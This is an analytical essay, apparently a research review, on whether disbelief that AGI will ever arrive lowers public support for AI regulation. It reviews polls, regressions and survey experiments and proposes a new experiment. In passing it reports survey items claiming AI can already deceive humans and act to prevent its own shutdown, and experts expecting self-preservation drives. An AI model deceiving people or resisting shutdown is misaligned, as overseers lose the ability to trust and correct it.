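The Sentience Institute, which studies how people regard artificial minds, began its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey in 2021 and repeated it in 2023. When asked how many years it would be until AI was sentient, meaning able to have feelings and experiences, 10% of Americans surveyed answered "never". When the options were yes, no and not sure, 23.8% ruled out sentient AI.

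Asking how many years something will take implies that it will happen. Respondents have to reject that premise to answer "never", and many would rather give a number. The second question made "no" an ordinary answer, and more than twice as many people expressed disbelief, even though respondents could also say they were undecided.

The median forecast in 2023 was five years for sentient AI and two for AGI, which would have put AGI in 2025. The Swedish survey took place just a year later. Americans and Swedes probably do not differ enough to explain the gap between two years and never, but the wording of the questions might. "AGI" is a technical term, and some people may have pictured a chatbot that can talk about anything, which they had good reason to expect soon. "All types of jobs" prompts people to think of the hardest job for a machine they can imagine.

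The topic of a survey's other questions may also affect the answers. In 2023 the Sentience Institute repeated some items from its main survey, which had a moral framing, in a supplement framed around risk and safety, to compare the two. In November and December 2024 it surveyed 1,099 Americans through the polling company Ipsos and 1,510 through Prolific, an online platform that researchers use to recruit participants, to see whether the source of the sample affects the answers.

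Sentience also differs from ability, since a machine might do all the mental work that people do without feeling anything. The AIMS comparison is better evidence of how question wording affects answers than of how many people doubt AGI. When YouGov asked in 2026 whether AI systems would eventually develop consciousness, 14% said this definitely would not happen, the same share that called AI surpassing human intelligence "not likely at all". The totals don't show whether these were the same people.

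### Doubts about particular abilities

Someone may accept that AI will be "more intelligent than people" and still doubt that it will be a good judge or comedian. YouGov's 2026 poll shows how common this could be. It asked each respondent how AI would compare with professionals in a decade at 15 activities, randomly selected from a list of 22 that included translating languages and performing surgery.

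For translation, 64% of Americans expected AI to be at least as good as professionals by the mid-2030s, compared with 26% for judging court cases and 25% for making complex ethical decisions. So at most about a quarter can expect AI to match professionals at everything on the list by then. Yet 54% said that AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so eventually. "Eventually" could mean a century from now, and some respondents may have taken "intelligent" to mean something like knowing facts and calculating quickly.

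In the same poll, respondents' answers about the future were similar to their answers about the present. For example, 54% thought AI was already at least as good as professionals at creating software, and 55% thought it would be in a decade. The biggest increase was for driving, from 30% to 42%. After the progress of the past few years, a forecast of almost no change in ten years is hard to defend. Many respondents may instead have been reporting how far they would trust a machine with the work.

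### Has disbelief grown?

Pollsters have to repeat the same question to measure a trend, and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that such data on AI are rare. One exception is YouGov's tracker on robots. Since January 2021, YouGov has asked about a thousand US adults roughly every six months which of several statements they most agree with. The options, listed in Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026), include that robots already have higher intelligence than humans, that they will be able to develop it, and that they never will. Respondents can also answer "none of these" or "don't know."

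YouGov runs a similar tracker in Britain. TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023) reports that in October 2023, 50% of Britons believed robots would be able to develop higher intelligence than humans, 19% believed they never would, and 18% did not know. The question presents "never" as an equal option, and the 19% who chose it fall between the 10% and the 23.8% in AIMS. But the word "robots" may make people think of metal bodies rather than software, and this is a growing problem because the tracker's wording has to stay the same.

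The question about AI becoming more intelligent than people is more useful for tracking recent change in the United States. YouGov asked 1,132 adults this question in March 2025 and 1,099 between March 31 and April 2, 2026.

| Will AI become more intelligent than people? | March 2025 | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It already is | 13% | 10% |
| Very likely | 25% | 20% |
| Somewhat likely | 22% | 24% |
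| Not very likely | 15% | 13% |
| Not likely at all | 9% | 14% |
| Not sure | 17% | 19% |

The share of respondents who firmly disbelieved that AGI will ever come rose from 9% to 14% between the two YouGov polls. This increase is probably real, because chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 3.5 points, given the margins of error YouGov reports. The share who doubted that AGI will come, firmly or not, rose only from 24% to 27%, which could easily be chance. Both polls used an opt-in panel, but any distortion from careless answers should be similar in both years.

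Firm disbelief grew during a year in which AI improved a lot, which is odd. One possible reason is that people were turning against the technology and did not want to say anything flattering about it. Between the two polls, the share expecting AI to have very negative effects on society rose from 17% to 24%, the share concerned that it would end the human race rose from 37% to 45%, and the share wanting it to be "much more regulated" rose from 41% to 48%. Fear and demand for regulation therefore rose along with disbelief in the totals, but the people who became disbelievers may not be the ones who became afraid, so the totals are weak evidence of what any individual disbeliever wants.

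Other polls show no surge in belief. Gallup (2026) found that Americans increasingly see AI as comparable to people, but not better. In a survey by the research company Public First, 55% of Americans believed AI would reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% the year before. The remaining 45% includes anyone who expects it later or doesn't know, so they can't all be counted as disbelievers.

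YouGov finished its 2026 poll months before the mathematical results that AI produced that autumn. Those results may have persuaded some disbelievers, though perhaps only a few, because most people do not judge intelligence by mathematics.

### What a good question would ask

A good question would describe AGI without using the term, and would separate mental work from physical work. For example:

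*Imagine AI that can do almost any mental task at least as well as a capable adult, including learning a new job. This does not include physical work. Do you think AI like this already exists, will exist one day, or will never exist, or are you not sure?*

How a survey describes AGI matters because people rate AI differently on different kinds of thinking. In YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, 44% of Americans said today's AI was better than humans at questions that need factual knowledge, and 18% said it was worse. For questions that need creativity, 25% said better and 37% said worse. If a survey just says "intelligent", each respondent chooses which kind of thinking to consider.

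Pollsters should then ask people who answer "one day" when they expect AGI to arrive. Asking about timing second avoids implying that AGI is bound to arrive, as a "how many years" question does. Pollsters should also ask everyone, except those who think AGI already exists, to rate the chance that it never will from 0 to 100. Unlike the Swedish question, this would distinguish people who are certain AGI will never come from those who think "never" is slightly more likely than not.

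Pollsters should ask people who answer "never" why they think so. Some will think a machine cannot have a mind, and others that the technology will reach a limit. But some may expect governments to ban AGI, or a war or another disaster to stop its development. Someone who expects a ban to succeed counts as a disbeliever, but may support the ban more strongly than anyone else. Grouping that person with someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy would make the average view of disbelievers almost meaningless.

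Researchers can measure agreement bias by splitting the sample at random. Half would say whether they agree that AGI will exist one day, and half whether they agree that it never will. If 60% agree in each half, at least 20% would have agreed with whichever statement they saw. Asking the same people again a month later would show how many have a stable opinion.

The survey also has to be large to compare disbelievers' views on regulation with everyone else's. If 14% of people are firm disbelievers and the weighting is like YouGov's, the survey would need about 4,500 respondents to measure disbelievers' support for a law with a 5-point margin of error. That size is not unusual for a large polling company. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 Americans whether AI would become more intelligent than people (YouGov, 2023).

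## Does disbelief lower support? The argument step by step

It seems natural to expect that people who think AGI will never come care less about laws on AI safety. The reasoning behind this has three premises:

1. People who disbelieve in AGI see less risk in AI.
2. People who see less risk in AI support regulation less.
3. Nothing else about disbelievers makes up the difference.

If all three are true, disbelievers on average support regulation less than other people do. The stronger conclusion, that disbelief lowers support, also requires the links to be causal rather than the result of some third trait, such as a lack of interest in technology.

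A little algebra shows what researchers would have to measure. Suppose disbelievers' perceived risk is lower than everyone else's by an amount *a*, each unit of perceived risk goes with *b* units of support, and all the other differences between the two groups add *c* units to disbelievers' support. The gap between disbelievers' support and everyone else's is then

*c* − *a* × *b*

and disbelievers are the less supportive group only if *c* is smaller than *a* × *b*. Researchers have estimated *b* several times. They have only indirect evidence about *a*, and very little about *c*.

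### People who see less risk want less regulation

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* gives the most detailed estimate of *b*, from a regression on the answers of 1,099 US adults in the summer of 2023. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that robots or AIs may harm them personally, people in the US and future generations. Their perceived risk is the average of these four ratings. Support for slowing AI is the average of three answers about public campaigns and government regulation to slow development. Support for bans is the average of three more, about banning AGI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans, and sentience in robots or AIs.

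Each coefficient below controls for the other rows of the table, as well as for demographics, politics and exposure to AI.

| One SD more of | Support for slowing AI (SD) | Support for bans (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |

On the original scales, a 1.6-point increase in perceived risk is associated with about 0.8 more points of support for slowing AI and 1.0 more for bans. These are large associations for survey data. Adding perceived risk to the model raised the share of variation explained from 28% to 46% for slowing AI and from 20% to 46% for bans. It also roughly halved the coefficients for trust in AI technologies, so trusting AI and seeing little risk in it overlap a good deal.

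Agreement bias may have inflated the result, because respondents who agree with everything score high on both risk and support. A rough check using one pair of opposite questions suggests the bias was probably mild. The average answer was 4.90 for supporting regulation that slows AI and 3.40 for opposing it, for a total of 8.30, while perfectly consistent answers would add up to 8.

More importantly for the argument, only one of the four "risk" items mentions extinction. It had the lowest average, 3.86, compared with 5.07 for harm to future generations. A disbeliever who gave extinction the minimum score of 1 and the other three harms a 6 would average 4.75, which is above the sample's mean of 4.56. Other things being equal, the regression would predict above-average support from that person. The regression leaves out beliefs about AGI, so it can't show how many disbelievers answer this way.

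The regression also covers only halts and bans, one of the three classes of regulation. All three items about bans concern machines that disbelievers may think will never exist. The study does not cover rules on present uses of AI or duties on developers, where a low opinion of AI's future might matter less.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* uses a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries to study support for regulation in general. People who saw AI as a high risk agreed more strongly than those who saw less risk that it "requires regulation". They also leaned more towards safety over innovation when choosing between pairs of invented proposals. Here too the risk could be of any kind, so someone worried about jobs and someone worried about extinction could both call AI "always a risk".

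*US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports an April 2023 poll of 2,444 Americans that separated fears of extinction from other worries about AI. It found that 51% supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% opposed it. Support was higher among people who expected more harm than good from AI, worried about it more, or thought extinction from AI within 50 years more likely. More people, 70%, wanted a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. People who expected AI to do more good than harm were again more likely to object, but the links with worry and with the perceived likelihood of extinction were not robust. The second premise therefore holds up well for halts and bans, but fear of extinction in particular may make little difference to support for policies closer to developer duties.

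### Reasons for rejecting the extinction warning

The first premise is harder to test because few surveys ask disbelievers how much risk they see. One indirect approach is to ask people who dismiss a warning about AI for their reasons. In May 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, from the think tank Rethink Priorities, reports a survey that asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the statement and why. About 31% (342 people) disagreed. Two researchers sorted their explanations into themes, and one explanation could count towards several.

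| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% | 11.2% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 7.3% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 6.7% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | 0.9% |

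"Not yet" answers were more than four times as common as "not capable" answers. One person had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". Another could not get Siri to take dictation reliably. These people were judging the AI they knew, and most made no claim about what machines can never do. Even some of the "not capable" answers were about consciousness or emotion rather than ability.

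Only about 17 people gave a "not capable" answer, but the sample probably included far more disbelievers. In the poll by Elsey and Moss, 15% of Americans thought it "not at all likely" that AI would become more intelligent than people. If the same was true of these 1,101 respondents, about 165 were firm disbelievers, and roughly nine in ten of them accepted the statement, had no clear view of it, or rejected it without giving this reason. Some may have written only that AI won't cause extinction, and the researchers didn't count reasons that were merely implied. People also aren't always aware of their real reasons.

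Whether someone rejects the statement is a poor guide to whether they reject regulation. Many respondents objected only to the comparison with nuclear war. One who did not believe in extinction still wanted AI "carefully used and monitored". Another, whose answer fell under "not capable", thought AI was nowhere near dangerous and that the only blocks needed were on present use, in the form of tags for people using it fraudulently. Rethink Priorities warns that people may support particular policies despite being sceptical about AI safety in general.

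The figures also come from an unweighted Prolific sample, and Prolific users seem to be less worried about AI than other Americans. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares the Sentience Institute's 2024 Prolific sample with its nationally representative one. Perceived threat from AI averaged 4.47 on a 7-point scale in the Prolific sample and 4.72 in the national one, and support for a ban on sentient AI was 57% and 66%, respectively. Demographic differences did not reliably explain the gaps, so the usual weighting may not remove them. Probably fewer than 31% of Americans reject the statement. An earlier Rethink Priorities survey estimated the population figure at 26%.

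Elsey and Moss offer a more direct test of the first premise by looking at how strongly three beliefs were linked to worrying about AI in daily life. Expecting more harm than good had the strongest link, followed by expecting extinction within 50 years, then believing that AI would become more intelligent than people. This suggests *a* is small, at least for everyday worry. But the analysis measured each belief's link by comparing people who were alike on the other two. If some people fear extinction because they expect superhuman AI, this comparison removes part of the effect the first premise describes.

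In the Swedish survey, some of the people who ruled out AI that can do every job still expected AI to cause mass unemployment, so people can disbelieve in artificial general intelligence and still think AI poses a substantial risk.

### People who know less about current AI

Some of the better evidence for the argument comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to steer AI away from large-scale risks. It has a stake in the answer because it wants much stricter rules. A research firm surveyed 2,000 US adults for the institute in September and October 2025. The institute's report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found that 73% of respondents support slow, heavily regulated development and 64% support an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. The institute calls the results a "clear mandate"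 for policymakers.

The survey in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) described expert-level AI as autonomous systems that "perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks", and superhuman AI as systems that far exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to the firm, "very few" respondents thought either would never be developed. Nearly half (49%) expected expert-level AI within two years. The descriptions named large companies trying to build these systems, which may have made "never" seem an odd answer.

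Another question asked how development would turn out, and more people said that advanced AI would be prevented (15% for expert-level AI and 23% for superhuman AI). The firm also scored respondents on 16 questions about what AI can already do. In the table, "cautious" respondents want the technology to be developed either never or only once people have confirmed that it is safe and controllable.

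| Score on current AI | Expert-level AI will be prevented | Cautious about expert-level AI | Superhuman AI will be prevented | Cautious about superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (24% of adults) | 8% | 71% | 15% | 72% |
| Moderate (61%) | 16% | 58% | 24% | 64% |
| Low (15%) | 26% | 45% | 31% | 49% |

People with low scores were also less worried. Only 48% of them considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 79% of people with high scores. This seems to fit the argument, since the group that most doubts advanced AI will arrive sees the least risk and wants the least caution.

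Bryson Gillette's "will be prevented" category covers prevention by government as well as by the limits of technology, so it mixes people who expect a ban with people who think the technology is impossible.

The score also partly measures the fear that it is supposed to predict. The correct answers included that AI can already deceive humans and that it can already act to prevent its own shutdown. Fewer than half of respondents got each of these right, and someone who already thinks of AI as powerful and dangerous would find those questions easier. Knowledge may still matter in its own right. In the seven-country survey, people who correctly answered three factual questions, about face recognition, the company Anthropic and deepfakes, were also more supportive of regulation.

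The difference in expectations is also too small to explain much of the difference in caution. People with low scores are 18 points more likely than people with high scores to expect expert-level AI to be prevented, but their caution is 26 points lower. If people who expect prevention were 30 points less likely to be cautious than people who don't, the 18-point difference would lower caution by only about 5 points (0.18 × 30), leaving 21 unexplained. Most of the gap must come from other differences, such as people with low scores knowing less about AI or thinking less often about its effects.

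Grouping people by self-rated knowledge gives the opposite result for knowledge but a similar one for expectations. Among adults who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 36% expected superhuman AI to be prevented, compared with 17% of those who claimed a basic understanding. The group claiming advanced or expert knowledge was also among the most supportive of unrestricted development, with 46% in favour. In both comparisons, then, the group that more often expects prevention is also more relaxed about regulation. Neither comparison shows whether the same individuals hold both views.

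### How AI experts' beliefs fit together

Experts have usually thought about AGI before a pollster asks, so their beliefs may be more connected than the public's. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, mostly academics. He defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. He asked respondents how much they agreed with nine statements and when they thought people should build AGI.

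Field found two clusters of beliefs. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to want AGI sooner, and to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI. Experts who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, and gave more weight to safety. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement that people can always turn AI off averaged 3.4 among experts who wanted AGI "soon" and 1.8 among those who said we should never build it.

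This is evidence that technical beliefs are associated with views on halting development, but those beliefs are mainly about control rather than whether AGI is coming. The question about when to build AGI also measures what experts want rather than what they predict, and saying that we should never build it is nearly the opposite of saying that nobody ever could.

In Field's survey, 42% of experts agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about." This statement is closer to the first premise, although it expresses doubt about timing rather than disbelief in AGI. But 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% agreed with both statements (42 + 77 − 100), which is nearly half of those who thought AGI too distant to worry about. Either they had other catastrophes in mind, or they thought researchers should be concerned about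 some risks that other people don't need to worry about.

The sample was small, and only about 10% of the people Field contacted took part. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and Field found most of them through the fellowship that funded his work. They rated the off-switch statement 1.29 on average, compared with 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for industry professionals. A few people with very consistent views may therefore account for some of the clustering.

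### What could make up the difference

Even if disbelievers see less risk, they may have other reasons to want regulation. In the poll by Elsey and Moss, older adults were much more sceptical than younger ones that AI would become more intelligent than people, and they thought extinction from AI less likely. If these beliefs alone determined support for a pause, the oldest group should have been the least supportive, but it was the most supportive. Women were also more sceptical than men about superhuman AI, yet more supportive of a pause.

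The regression in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* fits this pattern. Among people with the same perceived risk and trust, each additional SD of age was associated with 0.09 SD more support for slowing AI and 0.08 SD more for bans. Women were also more supportive of both. If disbelievers are older and more often female than average, these differences add slightly to *c*. But the older people who support a pause may not be the ones who doubt that AI will surpass us.

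Distrust could further raise disbelievers' support. Suppose, for illustration, that disbelievers' perceived risk is 0.3 SD lower than everyone else's. With *b* at 0.49, this corresponds to 0.15 SD less support for slowing AI. If disbelievers also scored 0.46 SD lower on both trust in AI companies and trust in AI technologies, their distrust would cancel the difference (0.46 × 0.14 + 0.46 × 0.18 ≈ 0.15). This is plausible, because someone who thinks companies are lying about AGI has an obvious reason to distrust them. The difference would be harder to cancel for bans, because it would be 0.18 SD and trust in companies has no clear link with support. Disbelievers would have to score more than a full SD lower on trust in AI technologies.

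Confidence in government could work in the same direction. Two of the three questions behind the "trust in government" score ask whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Someone who expects AI to stay less intelligent than people may more easily believe that officials can control it. Someone who expects superintelligence might think a law is badly needed but doubt that it would work.

People's general outlook on technology also matters. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,524 US adults in 2021 for *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* and found that individualism, egalitarianism, risk aversion and "techno-skepticism" were important drivers of attitudes to AI. Techno-sceptics dislike using new technology and are cynical about the intentions of the people who develop it. They may well also doubt those people's promises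 about AGI, though the survey did not ask. The study also found that seeing benefits in AI made people more supportive of its use but did not drive their views on governing it. Disbelievers who expect little good from AI therefore won't necessarily want more rules for that reason alone.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* maps how Germans' answers to different survey questions depend on one another, and finds that whether people consider EU regulation adequate is among the best predictors of their support for legal requirements. A disbeliever can judge existing rules too weak because of scams or biased hiring software. But Germans who feared that AI might become uncontrollable were more likely to consider regulation insufficient. Disbelievers probably have less of that fear, so they may be less likely to find existing rules inadequate and support regulation as a result.

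None of these studies measures *c* for disbelievers, but they show that it could be positive and that, for slowing AI, a plausible value could cancel *a* × *b*. The third premise is therefore the weakest. A survey experiment could avoid this problem by measuring the belief's total effect on support, without having to identify every way the belief affects it.

### The comparison missing from open data

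In the survey behind the 0.49 and 0.59 coefficients, the same 1,099 people answered questions about slowing and banning AI and about how many years it will take to create the first AGI, the first human-level AI and the first superintelligence (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*). But the published correlations mainly relate combined scores, such as perceived threat and trust, to one another, and the published regressions relate such scores to demographics. The median timelines leave out the people of interest here, those who think the technology will never arrive.

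No published table, from this survey or any other, appears to compare people's timelines with their support for policy. Elsey and Moss come closest, with a matrix of simple correlations between all their questions about AI, including whether it will become more intelligent than people and whether to pause research. But the question about intelligence includes no dates, and a correlation across all its answers does not separate firm disbelievers from people who are merely doubtful. Their discussion of who supports a pause covers expected harm, worry and extinction, but not belief in superhuman AI.

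Because the data from the 2023 survey are public, anyone could compare the people who answered "never" with everyone else. The researchers deliberately left "AGI" undefined, so it would be sensible to repeat the comparison with the survey's question on how likely AI is to become more intelligent than people. Even then, the survey may include too few disbelievers to detect a difference. If 10% of respondents are disbelievers, there are about 110 of them, and the margin of error on the difference in average support is about 0.2 SD. The gap of 0.15 SD in the example above would be too small to distinguish from chance.

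## Experiments that change what people expect

Even a survey large enough to find a gap between disbelievers and everyone else would not show that disbelief caused it. People who generally dislike AI may both expect more harm from it and want more laws against it, without either opinion causing the other. If dislike had a correlation of 0.7 with both perceived risk and support for slowing AI, and nothing else linked risk to support, those two would still have a correlation of 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7), as large as the coefficient in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*. That study controlled for trust in AI, which probably captures some but not all of the dislike.

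A survey experiment that tried to convince people AGI is impossible would rule out dislike as the explanation, but none appears to have been published. Researchers have instead given people different dates for the arrival of advanced AI, good and bad news about it, or the chance to use it, and then asked about policy.

### Advanced AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060

Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University ran the experiment that comes closest. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, with a date of 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group. The fourth read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and gave their views on policies such as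 limits on automation, retraining and a universal basic income, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which holds that people think about near events more concretely than distant ones. The theory implies that the 2026 forecast should have caused the most alarm, but only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. Taken together, the three forecasts increased concern about technological unemployment without changing policy preferences, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025).

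Menon and Zhang suggest that a forecast of 2060 may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. That is plausible, because a forecast read in March 2024 that AI would be replacing nurses by 2026 left less than three years for it to happen. However, the experiment did not test how credible people found the forecasts. Some people also found near dates believable. In the Sentience Institute's survey a year earlier, the median American expected AGI within two years, though "AGI" may have sounded less drastic than nursing jobs disappearing.

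Chance could also explain the pattern. Suppose the 2060 forecast raised worry by 0.14 SD and the 2026 forecast raised it by 0.08 SD. In groups of this size, only the 0.14 SD increase would be statistically significant, but the difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance. To show that the distant date worked better, Menon and Zhang would need a significant difference between the 2060 and 2026 groups, not just between the 2060 group and people who read nothing.

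### What the null result can exclude

The abstract reports which effects were significant but not how large they were. The sample size still shows what the experiment was able to find. With two groups of n people each, the smallest difference that researchers can reliably detect is about

2.8 × √(2/n) SD

"Reliably" here means 80% of the time. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual threshold for ruling out chance, and 0.84, the extra margin needed to pass that threshold that often. Four equal groups from Menon and Zhang's sample would have 610 people each, so the formula gives 0.16 SD. Combining the three forecast groups and comparing them with the fourth lowers this to 0.13 SD.

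| True difference between groups | On an evenly split yes-or-no question | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 SD | 10 points | 390 |
| 0.16 SD | 8 points | 610 |
| 0.10 SD | 5 points | 1,570 |
| 0.06 SD | 3 points | 4,360 |
| 0.05 SD | 2.5 points | 6,270 |

Suppose a message raised perceived risk by 0.3 SD, and each SD of perceived risk raised support by 0.5 SD, which is about the effect in the 2023 survey if its association were entirely causal. Support would then rise by 0.15 SD, which a comparison of two groups of 610 would miss about one time in four.

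The assumed increase of 0.3 SD in perceived risk is also probably too large, because the forecasts had so little effect on worry. If the increase was 0.1 SD, support would rise by only 0.05 SD, and the same comparison would detect this about one time in seven. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a short text about dates doesn't cause large changes in support, but weak evidence about whether perceived risk affects support, because it barely changed perceived risk.

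The result also bears only indirectly on AGI disbelief. The policies were about automation and jobs, and a person can want money for retraining without having any opinion on safety testing. No participant read that AGI is impossible, and a forecast of 2060 instead of 2030 still implies that it will arrive, which a disbeliever rejects. The survey also predates the advances of 2025 and 2026, so participants may have found a forecast of human-level AI within two years harder to believe than people would now.

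### Good news, bad news and demand for intervention

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024, enough participants to find smaller effects. Some participants read an invented politician's statement, which was pessimistic, optimistic or balanced about what automation and AI would do to the economy. Among participants who read no statement, 64% said politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The table shows how each statement changed the answers.

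| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | The same change in SDs | Mention job losses as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +0.14 | +12.1 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +0.08 | +5.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −0.05 | −2.9 points |

Even the pessimistic statement had an effect too small for Menon and Zhang to detect reliably. With two groups of 610, they would have missed an effect of that size about one time in three. So the two experiments don't really conflict, and the earlier null result may be partly due to the smaller sample.

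None of the statements changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs, so that fear can't explain the results, though concern about jobs in general might. But the politician also promised policies to match the forecast, such as protecting workers in the pessimistic version, so some readers may have been agreeing with the promise rather than reacting to the prediction.

All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies, a category that included stronger regulation of AI. Just thinking about AI for a few minutes may make people slightly more supportive of such constraints. If so, comparing people who read an optimistic text with people who read nothing would understate how much the optimism itself reduces support.

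Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences between the groups. The smaller sample makes this result less conclusive. By the formula above, a survey with four groups of about 750 could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, so it would probably have missed an effect that had halved.

An experiment on AI and the environment produced much larger changes in belief. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) told some of their 2,142 American participants that AI could cut energy use in buildings, and told others that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The first message raised the average rating by 20.5 points, and the second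 lowered it by 29.4.

Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, measured on a scale with the same range, changed much less. Bad news raised it by 5.4 points and good news lowered it by 4.2 points, though the drop could be due to chance (one-sided p = 0.069). The drop was clearer, at 6.0 points, when the text cited a news article rather than a scientific study.

Dividing the change in support by the change in belief gives about 0.20 for the good news (4.2/20.5) and 0.18 for the bad news (5.4/29.4), so each one-point change in belief changed support by roughly a fifth of a point. If answers to the two questions were about equally spread out, a change of one SD in belief would change support by about 0.2 SD, less than half the 0.49 in the 2023 survey.

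One would expect this if part of the survey association came from a general dislike of AI. But the evidence comes from only one experiment, on environmental harm rather than safety, and its margins of error are about as large as the estimates. The calculation also assumes that the texts affected support only by changing that one belief.

Brodeur and colleagues found a bigger effect on a policy closer to the subject of the text. Good news about AI in buildings raised support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling by 15.4 points. By analogy, a text arguing that AGI is impossible might change views on banning superintelligence but have little effect on views on deepfakes.

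### Using AI instead of reading about it

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine*, had people use AI instead of reading about it. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts. Each had to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge two opposing arguments and answer questions about a difficult text. Participants were randomly assigned instructions that either encouraged them to use ChatGPT or told them not to.

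The people encouraged to use it did not feel that their jobs were at greater risk. They became less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity and less likely to support government limits on it. This fits the argument that people who see less risk want less regulation. But they also became more likely to see AI as beneficial, which alone could have reduced their support for limits.

Their views on social policy moved the other way. They expressed more support for progressive policies and placed themselves further to the left, although they felt no more at risk. Haslberger and colleagues think the participants expected to benefit from AI themselves but worried about other workers. Whatever the explanation, support for government action can rise even when people see no greater risk to themselves. Because views on the two kinds of policy moved in opposite directions, answers to a single question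 about whether "the government should do more about AI" could have shown no change.

Earlier experiments also suggest that the effect depends on the policy. In three earlier studies by Zhang, raising awareness of automation did not increase support for preparing workers for it, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2019). Haslberger and colleagues describe another experiment in which information about technological risks raised support for slowing technological change, but not for compensating people who lose out. In a study that Battiston and colleagues cite, workers watched videos of language models doing the most common task in their occupation. The videos affected support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution.

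So support for retraining and a basic income may be a poor test of whether beliefs about AI affect support for regulating it. But Menon and Zhang also asked about limits on automation, which are closer to a halt, and found no effect on support for those either.

In June 2026, two Cornell economists registered *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial with 1,500 planned participants (Bottan and Preuss 2026). One group watches a video about technology replacing workers, another watches one about technology making workers more productive, and the control group watches one about an unrelated economic theorem. The outcomes include an index of support for AI-specific regulation. With about 500 people per video, the trial can reliably detect differences of about 0.18 standard deviations. Because the videos are about technology's effects on work, the results will bear on AGI disbelief only indirectly.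 The registry listed no results by late October. A second registered experiment, *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, covers views on AI governance in low- and middle-income countries.

### The missing experiment

To find out whether disbelief in AGI lowers support for regulation, researchers need to induce disbelief in randomly chosen people. One group would read a serious case that AGI is impossible, perhaps based on Landgrebe and Smith's argument that nobody can model the human mind well enough to build AGI. Another would read an equally serious case that AGI is coming. A third would read about AI without any prediction, since reading about AI at all may raise support for regulation.

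All three texts should describe the same present abilities and harms, including the mathematical proofs of 2026. A text that denied AGI by mocking today's chatbots would also create hype scepticism, and nobody could tell whether that or disbelief in AGI had changed people's minds. None of the texts should say whether AI is dangerous or needs regulation.

After reading, participants would rate how convincing the text was and estimate the chance, from 0 to 100, that AGI will never exist. Without these answers, a null result could mean that nobody believed the text. Participants would then rate several kinds of harm separately, because someone could become less afraid of extinction but stay just as afraid of fraud.

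The policy questions should cover all three classes of regulation:

- **Present-use rules:** requiring platforms to remove intimate deepfakes within 48 hours.
- **Developer duties:** requiring outside safety tests and incident reports for the most capable models.
- **Halts and bans:** pausing the development of more capable models and, in a separate question, permanently banning superintelligence.

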